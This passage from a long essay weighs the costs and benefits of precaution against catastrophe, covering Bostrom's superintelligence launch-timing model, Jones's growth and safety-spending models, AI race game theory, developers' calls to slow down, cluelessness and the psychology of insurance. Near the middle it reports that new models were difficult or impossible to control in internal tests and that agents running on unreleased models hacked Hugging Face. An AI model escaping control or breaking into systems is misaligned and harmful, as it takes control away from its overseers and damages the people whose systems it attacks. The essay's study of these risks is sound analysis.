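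*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka 2023) compared regions with different energy-saving targets. Extreme temperatures killed more people where the targets were higher, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The paper estimates that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year.

Electricity prices also rose, which led to more winter deaths. According to a brief from the Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, deaths from the higher prices probably outnumbered deaths from the accident within four years. The accident's toll was a projected 130 deaths from radiation and about 1,232 from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. Without the evacuation, radiation might have killed more people. The two studies differ partly because higher prices explain only 10–30% of the fall in electricity use, so a study of prices alone leaves out most of the campaigns'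 effect.

Comparing the shutdown with the accident is slightly unfair, because closing other reactors could only prevent future accidents. But on He and Tanaka's estimate, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than five accidents as deadly as Fukushima every year to save more lives than the energy-saving campaigns took. Only the possibility of a far worse accident could have justified that many deaths. Japan might also have avoided many of them, even with the reactors closed, by telling old people to keep their air conditioning on.

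### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares AI development to heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a controlled superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

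(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The general version allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Write m₀ for the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ for the chance after a successful launch, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400 here. Write q₀ and q₁ for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

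x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

### How long to wait

Safety research could make a later launch less dangerous, so Bostrom also calculates how long it is worth waiting. He assumes that the launch risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and that everyone has a constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying from other causes.

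Suppose the risk from launching is 50% and falls by a twentieth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by 2.5 percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, but a launch would have had an even chance of killing them anyway, so the wait costs only about 1.25 points. It is worth waiting. By the time the risk is down to 20%, another year would remove just 1 point and cost 2. The gain and the loss balance when the risk is about 32%. In general, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

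(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. Bostrom's formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
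| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

Waiting longer makes the launch safer, but fewer of the people alive today survive to benefit from it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years and waiting nine years gives 774. Waiting 60 years would cut the risk to about 2%, but life expectancy would drop to 336 years, because nearly four-fifths of today's people would die before the launch.

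The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes an annual death rate of 2.5%, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At 0.8%, the risk at which it is best to launch falls from 32% to about 12%, although the death rate would rise as people alive today grew older.

For someone who accepts the median AI researcher's risk estimate of 5%, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk to about 2.7% to raise life expectancy at the model's death rate. At the actual death rate, cutting it to 4.3% would be enough.

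Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing, usually for a few months or years. Safety tests make a fixed launch date unnecessary, since developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Relying on tests works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

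### Impatience and pauses that go wrong

People who care less about the distant future have less to gain from a very long life. If they discount each future year by 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years to them, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk they would accept to launch now rather than never then falls from 97% to 44%. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait rises from 9 years to 15. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the best wait falls to 6 years, because delay also postpones the improvement.

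Each extra year of life may also be worth less than the one before. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails. When he allows for this, the best waiting times get somewhat longer.

A badly run pause could make things worse. Bostrom warns that it might drive AI development into secret or military projects, or let computer hardware improve so much during the pause that progress is dangerously sudden afterward. The pause might also never end. In one of his examples, waiting nine years adds 74 years to life expectancy, but a 10% chance that the pause becomes permanent would cancel the whole gain. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

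### Growth against extinction

AI might make people much richer without making them live longer. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. In the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year while it runs, but also has some chance each year of causing extinction. Society decides how long to run it, and the survivors stay at the level of consumption they have reached. They should keep running it until

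value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or roughly six times yearly consumption. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1%, society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. If the risk is 2%, the threshold falls to five times. Americans already value life more highly than that, so they should never turn the AI on.

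How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a parameter called γ. With a yearly risk of 1%, Jones gets:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption makes life better by the same amount, so there is always more to gain. When γ is 2, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, and Americans are already near it. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American's life is 6, infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify at most a 1-in-7 chance of extinction, compared with staying at today's income.

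Lower mortality raises the tolerable risk of extinction because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones describes the gain as "in the same units" as extinction risk. If AI doubled everyone's life expectancy, and people cared only about years of life, a risk of up to 50% would be worth taking, however quickly extra consumption loses value. So someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer has reason to tolerate much less risk than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

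In the model, poorer people also have reason to accept more risk than richer people. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own yearly consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, this person should accept a total risk of about 10%, while the average American should accept none. Bostrom likewise expects people who are old, sick or poor to have more to gain from an early launch.

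Jones says the yearly risks are made up. When γ is 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the model's answer from running the AI for 40 years to never running it, and no forecaster can tell those two risks apart. The model is therefore more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making it.

Jones's simple model also assumes that the economy wouldn't grow without AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) allows for growth of 2% a year without AI, which reduces the best running time for the AI from 37 years to 15 in one case and to zero in another. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, when AI would bring growth of 30% a year. The added safety outweighs the lost growth only if extra consumption loses value slowly as people consume more, and either society discounts the future at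 a low rate or the pause achieves the larger cut.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's model is person-affecting, so it gives no weight to later generations. He states this restriction explicitly, and notes that in 2003 he showed very long delays could be worthwhile from an impersonal point of view if they lowered existential risk.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, is alarmed that Bostrom's analysis sets aside future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom can always say he was only working out what one moral view implies, while policymakers may take the conclusion as advice. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for later.

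How much future generations change the answer depends on how much people care about them. Suppose each person considers the loss of all later generations as bad as losing F years of their own life. Launching is then better than never launching if

x < 1,360 ÷ (1,400 + F)

If F is 1,400 years, the highest tolerable risk falls from 97% to 49%. It would fall to 10% only if F were about 12,000 years.

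Much less concern for later generations would justify a longer wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations could wait 22 years instead of 9. That would cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

Governments spend far more on people alive today than on the distant future, which somewhat supports Bostrom's restriction. But people can spend little on the distant future and still object strongly to ending it.

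### Killing 97% of people

Bostrom says the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. Under his simplest model, it would therefore also be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but nearly everyone would consider the killing monstrous.

Anyone who cares about future generations has a reason to think the original gamble, with its 97% chance of leaving nobody alive, is worse than the certain death of 97% of people, because the 240 million survivors could have descendants and rebuild. Even a later launch with a 32% risk has the same effect on life expectancy as killing about 2.6 billion people for certain and extending the lives of the rest.

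A defender can reply that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is morally acceptable. Deliberately killing people may also be worse than allowing a technology that could kill them, and a bargain that is certain to kill some people and enrich others is very unequal. These replies are reasonable, but they all rely on something other than life expectancy, such as rights or fairness. If those count against killing 97% of people, they might also count against risking everyone's life without asking them.

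The objection is weaker when the risk is very small. Many people accept a vaccine that kills one in a million recipients, because each of them expects to benefit. However, they can usually choose whether to take it.

### Who agreed to the operation

Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about informed consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody can opt out of the launch of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

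Häggström also argues that people care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. He guesses that most people would turn down the chance to live to 1,000 if it carried even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives but argues that its effects roughly cancel, since grandparents might want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. His argument leaves out people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died.

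Häggström's claim is a guess, but the polls so far don't suggest that a majority would consent. In the *Politico* poll, fewer than a third of American adults wanted AI development to continue.

A pause also raises a problem of consent. Someone with a terminal illness might gladly accept a 20% risk from superintelligence, and pausing overrides that person's choice just as launching overrides the choice of people who would refuse. Since one decision has to apply to everyone, Häggström's majority test seems a fairer way to make it than comparing average life expectancies.

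### Another treatment

The comparison with surgery is most persuasive if the patient has no other treatment. Medical research might provide one by slowing ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of narrower AI tools. Bostrom accepts that this could justify a much longer delay. Suppose we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and be no more likely to die first than they now are in a wait of less than 10 years. But he treats this as a variation on his model and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

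A small chance of another treatment makes little difference to the choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If there were a 10% chance that people would soon live for 1,400 years without superintelligence, the highest tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 87%, and a 50% chance would lower it to 49%. Longevity research has a larger effect on how long to wait, because it would keep people alive while safety research continued.

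Superintelligence might also fail to deliver the benefits even if it killed no one. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lengthen everyone's life, but whoever controlled the technology could keep the treatments for themselves. They could also treat other people so badly that those people would rather be dead, and Bostrom's model includes no outcome worse than death.

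## Doubts that precaution would work

Someone can think a catastrophe likely, value safety highly, and still refuse a precaution because it would do too little to lower the risk.

### What safety spending would have to achieve

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. But that figure applies only if the whole risk is removed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer, given that the money might remove only part of the risk.

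The model has a single moment of danger, some years away. People choose what share of GDP to spend on safety each year until then. These are its main quantities, with the baseline values in Jones's working paper:

- δ₀ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything on safety (1%).
- φ is the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove (half).
- ξ is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP on it (half).
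- T is the number of years until the moment of danger (10).
- V is the value of the life that people would lose, in years of average consumption. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. Jones reduces this to about 120, mainly because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left by then.

With these values, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If people spend a share x of GDP each year, the remaining risk is roughly

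(1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−ξTx)

When x is close to zero, raising it lowers the risk at a rate of ξ × T × φ × δ₀. Multiplying this by V gives the benefit, which Jones compares with the consumption that people give up. Each further dollar removes less risk and hurts more, because people have less left to live on. So if the first dollar isn't worth spending, no amount is. The best amount to spend is therefore zero when

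ξ × T × WTP < 1

where WTP, the willingness to pay, is φ × δ₀ × V. It is what people would give up to get rid of all the removable risk. At the baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's income, and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Since this is well above 1, the model recommends spending, but less favorable assumptions reverse the answer:

| Case | ξ | T | WTP | Product | Best yearly spending |
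|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 10 | 0.6 | 3 | 15.8% of GDP |
| Spending is a fifth as effective | 0.1 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Nothing |
| Only a tenth of the risk is removable | 0.5 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.6 | Nothing |
| The risk is 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.5 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.3 | Nothing |

Jones doesn't know how large the risk is or how much of it spending could remove, so he ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share that spending could remove ranged from none to all of it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it.

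Jones compares these figures with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. But Jones concedes that the pandemic was relatively short, and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

The spending figures are too high by the dam test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $136,000. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The working paper's equations include ten years of spending in the fall in risk, but only one year of sacrifice in the cost to people. If both sides include ten years, T (the number of years) drops out of the rule, and the best amount to spend is zero when ξ × WTP is below 1. The baseline value is then 0.3 instead of 3, so the best amount is zero. It would also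 be zero in most of the simulated runs.

At a 5% risk, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the corrected score is 1.5 and the best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP a year. Someone who accepts Jones's other assumptions therefore has a strong reason to spend on safety if they put the risk at 5%, but not if they put it at 1%.

Effectiveness matters just as much, and Jones's figure for it is an assumption. Shulman and Thornley expected less than $400 billion to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's baseline, that sum would lower the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth as much. The comparison is rough, because Shulman and Thornley's programme also covers pandemics and nuclear war. Still, the cheapest safety measures may well achieve far more per dollar than a programme that costs a year's GDP does on average. In slides from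 August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending about $100 billion a year. At a 1% risk, that spending would pass the corrected test if it were about three times as effective as the baseline assumes.

The economist Danial Lashkari questions whether a government can buy safety separately from AI development. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. They would then delay medicines and reduce growth, losses that Jones's budget leaves out. Lashkari also finds the comparison with COVID-19 weak, because the pandemic's deaths and the cost of preventing them were clear, while it is less clear what an investment against AI catastrophe would consist of.

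### When a rival carries on

A government that stops building dangerous AI may achieve little if another government continues. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Companies reason similarly. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones called their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Each company expects the same outcome whether or not it slows down, and suspects that it is more careful than its rivals, so it stays in the race.

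Whether rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much they fear the catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if its rival does, assuming the winner takes everything. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is equally bad for both states. The harm from losing control, C, is measured against the benefit of a safe win, so C = 3 means losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

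For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the model's formulas give one state these expected payoffs:

| Harm (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does. The same is true of its rival, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 0.28, although both would get 0.50 by pausing. When C is 3, the state should pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too. When C is 10, it should pause even if its rival races. The state's best strategy changes at about C = 1.6 and C = 8.9.

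The model also shows that a pause by one state might achieve little. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, the other wins 82% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12%. If both pause, the chance falls to zero. Bessent's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a pause by America alone would work, but not to reject one that binds both countries.

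A state with a clear lead has more freedom to pause. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. It should pause once C is above about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state should keep racing until C is about 3.6, even if the leader has paused. Pausing becomes more attractive to both states when winning brings a smaller advantage.

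Roussel and colleagues make pausing look easier than it is. Their model has only two states, and neither can cheat. A state that pauses can still win the race, and its system is then certain to be safe, so "pausing" means careful development rather than a ban. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as part of their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

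Cheating is a serious obstacle to an agreement to pause AI development. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". A country that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead, so each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise.

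The United States and China began to discuss these problems in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

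The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

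These agreements don't limit how fast either country develops AI, so they hardly weaken Bessent's argument for now. But they make it harder to say that China won't discuss restraint at all, and in Shenzhen the American president was the one who objected to regulation.

Rivalry is also no reason to reject precautions that slow nobody down. If American researchers find a better way to detect deception in AI systems, they can use it and also share it with Chinese companies. Rivalry doesn't explain all the opposition to a slowdown either, since many researchers in the 2023 survey preferred faster progress even if every project changed pace together.

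### Developers who warn of catastrophe and keep building

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Axios, he wrote this in support of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who was leaving rather than contribute to what Coxon sees as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Hubinger stayed, and he believes Anthropic is trying its best.

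In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues for continuing to build AI because, if careful companies don't, humanity will either lose its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When people choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

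Amodei wants AI to develop more slowly. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators inside every leading company, an agreement between companies and democratic governments to limit the pace of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with China. He still calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

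Amodei's defense of Anthropic depends on the company lowering the total risk. Suppose the risk would be 20% without it. If Anthropic's example removes 3 percentage points and the extra competition adds 2, the risk falls to 19%. If the competition adds 4, it rises to 21%. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds them up. He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy, but nobody can observe how AI would have developed without Anthropic.

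Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf agrees a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a strong financial reason to believe its participation makes the world safer. This is a reason to want evidence from people with less to gain, though it doesn't refute Amodei's argument.

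A company that would slow down if its rivals did should welcome rules that bind them all, so its response to such rules is one test of whether rivalry is its real reason for continuing. Amodei proposes legislation of this kind. But the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, which Axios reports, is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company can object to a bill because it is badly written, but that objection has nothing to do with its rivals.

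Many employees want restraint that applies to everyone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies establish shared safety standards, so he must think a slowdown can be useful even if some companies don't join.

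By November, some employees doubted that their companies should release or even train stronger models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the newest models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies.

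Keeping a model internal would stop criminals from using it through a public product, but would do much less to prevent the model from escaping human control. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so hurts it. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases. Several employees still feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

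### Precautions that raise the risk

A precaution can also backfire. Suppose the dam engineer has to drill into the wall every year to carry out the $10 million repair, and the drilling has a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing a collapse. The repair removes a 1-in-2,000 risk and adds a 1-in-5,000 risk, so it prevents three expected deaths a year instead of five. At $5 million per life, that is worth $15 million, which is still more than the repair costs. If the drilling had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a collapse, the repair would cause more expected deaths than it prevented. A critic who rejects a precaution because it could backfire therefore also has to say how likely that is.

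Defenses against asteroids could have this problem. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Nature* in 1994 that technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. The natural risk is so small that even a slight chance of misuse could exceed it. Kosonen cites an estimate that an asteroid at least 10 km wide has a 1-in-15-billion chance of causing extinction this century. If a deflection system had a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction through misuse, it would add 15 times as much risk as it could remove. Searching for asteroids doesn't have this drawback, so it makes sense to search first and build a deflection system only if astronomers find something dangerous.

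Safety measures may also encourage people to take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that laws requiring seat belts saved lives, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more dangerously.

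AI safety research can make AI more useful and so speed up its development. For example, researchers developed methods for training models on human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. The same methods made chatbots much better products, which brought more money and competition into the field. The research may not have increased the risk overall, since models that ignore their users' wishes would be dangerous too, but any estimate of its safety benefit should also account for the faster development.

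A slowdown could backfire in the ways Bostrom describes, for example by driving AI development into secret projects. Some economists worry about slower growth more generally. Jones describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on a "time of perils", in which people have dangerous technology but aren't yet rich enough to spend what they should on safety. If we are in such a period, it may be best to grow faster to get through it sooner. At a yearly risk of 0.2%, the total risk is about 10% over 50 years and about 18% over 100 years.

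That argument assumes that the danger depends mainly on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the danger comes instead from each new system that companies build before they understand the last one, going faster gives them less time to prevent mistakes without reducing the number of dangerous systems. Amodei argues for a slowdown on these grounds. Both views can be partly right, because a slower pace might lower the risk from AI while leaving people exposed for longer to nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

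### Effects that nobody can foresee

Even a precaution that works as planned will have effects for centuries, and most of them are impossible to predict. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman illustrated this with the example of a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If people should judge actions by all their consequences, it seems that nobody can know whether any action is right.

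The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues that many such cases are harmless. Helping someone across the road might change the traffic, and so change who meets whom and which children are born. One of those children might become a tyrant, but a tyrant could equally be born because you didn't help. Since we have no reason to think either choice makes this more likely, the unknown effects cancel in the expected-value calculation. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

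Other unknown effects can't be assumed to cancel out. In cases of complex cluelessness, people have some reasons to expect an action to improve the distant future and others to expect it to do harm, but they don't know how to weigh them. A charity that saves children's lives also affects population growth, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad in the long run. A long pause in AI development might give democracies time to write better laws, or give a dictatorship time to catch up. Not knowing which of these outcomes is more likely doesn't justify treating them as equally likely.

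Suppose a pause would lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, but might raise or lower the risk of a permanent world dictatorship by up to 3 points. If dictatorship is half as bad as extinction, the overall effect could be anywhere from as good as cutting extinction risk by 2.5 points to as bad as raising it by 0.5 points. Someone who can't narrow that range can't tell whether pausing is better than not pausing.

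Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that people who want to do as much good as possible lack a convincing theory that supports their usual priorities among causes, if they care about the distant future and are honest about their uncertainty. Under one plausible rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every reasonable way of assigning the probabilities. That rule would permit either the pause in the example or carrying on.

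Cluelessness about long-run effects doesn't favor inaction. The distant effects of building superintelligence, or of leaving the decision to whichever company moves fastest, are at least as hard to foresee as those of pausing. An official who rejects a pause because nobody knows its long-run effects would need to explain why the same ignorance isn't a reason to reject development.

The cluelessness objection also has less force the more someone cares about people alive today, and it is a much greater problem for longtermists. The effects of Shulman and Thornley's programme in this decade are uncertain only in the ordinary way, and evidence about vaccines, wastewater testing and AI safety research can reduce that uncertainty.

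## The psychological explanation

People who refuse a precaution usually give a reason, such as a tiny probability, an unreliable forecast or a high cost, but that may not be why they refuse. Psychologists and economists have tested this idea mostly with insurance, which has a clear price, so they can compare what people pay for protection with what it is worth.

### Insuring against rare losses

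Insurance is most useful against rare, ruinous losses. Most people can pay for a $100 repair themselves, but losing a house could leave them poor for life, so they have good reason to pay somewhat more than the expected loss to insure it.

In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) found that people preferred to insure against likely, small losses rather than unlikely, large ones. In one of their experiments, which Theil describes in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, participants imagined drawing a ball from each of six urns, which held 1,000 balls apiece. In the first urn, one ball was blue, and drawing it would cost 1,000 points. In the last, 250 balls were blue, and drawing one would cost 4 points. The expected loss from each urn was 1 point, and insurance cost the same.

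*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, summarizes a farm-management game that had the same result. Players could insure against each of five natural hazards for $500, slightly more than the $495 expected loss from each. The rarest hazard had a 1-in-500 chance of costing $247,500, enough to lose the farm, and only 33% of players insured against it. The most common had a 1-in-4 chance of costing $1,980, and 73% insured against it.

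Slovic and colleagues offered two explanations in 1977. People may prefer gambling on a large loss to accepting a small one for certain, or they may refuse to protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold. The second would be small-probability discounting, but as a habit rather than a rule people have justified to themselves. The farm players may also have seen insurance as an investment, since a policy against a likely loss has a good chance of paying out.

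The result turned out to be fragile. Theil gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices, but described each risk as a number of losses per thousand instead of as balls in an urn, and used money instead of points. Here are the shares who bought insurance:

| Chance of the loss | Farm game | Vienna students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | 60% |
| 0.2% | 33% | – |
| 0.5% | – | 59% |
| 1% | 45% | 57% |
| 5% | 52% | 42% |
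| 10% | 49% | 37% |
| 25% | 73% | 28% |

The expected loss was the same at every probability in each experiment, yet the pattern in Vienna was the opposite of the one in the farm game. After comparing several such experiments, Theil concluded that the original preference was an artefact of the format of the probabilities and losses.

The urn players and the Vienna students only said what they would do. Economists later repeated the test with real losses. Participants first earned money, almost always $60, by answering a general-knowledge quiz. They then made 18 choices about whether to insure that money, knowing that one choice, picked at random, would count. When the expected loss and the insurer's markup stayed the same, they bought more insurance against the less likely losses.

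Low probability alone doesn't explain why many people leave themselves exposed to disasters. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports that only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance. Price doesn't fully explain the lack of coverage either, since even subsidies covering 90% of the premium failed to increase flood insurance sales in the 1970s. Some homeowners may count on public help, and the federal government did pay $1.2 billion in housing assistance after Harvey.

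### Paying nothing or paying too much

Averages can hide how differently people treat the same small risk. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, when the chance of loss ranged from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents.

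McClelland and colleagues then raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%. Bids split in the same way and stayed split through 50 rounds. But people can't learn much about a 1% risk from 50 rounds, since there is a 61% chance that the loss never happens in that time.

If nine people out of ten bid nothing and the tenth bids $4, the average bid is 40 cents, which equals the expected loss even though nobody bid close to that amount. Similarly, a public that seems moderately concerned about a catastrophe may consist largely of people who dismiss it and people who dread it.

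Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found a similar division with much smaller probabilities and large sums of money. They gave some participants exact probabilities and others only vague ones. When the probability was vague, fewer people refused to pay anything for insurance, and those who would pay offered more. In that group, the amount people would pay was much more closely related to their worry than to their estimate of the probability. Making the loss 1,000 times as likely had almost no effect on what they would pay, although it should make insurance worth about 1,000 times as much.

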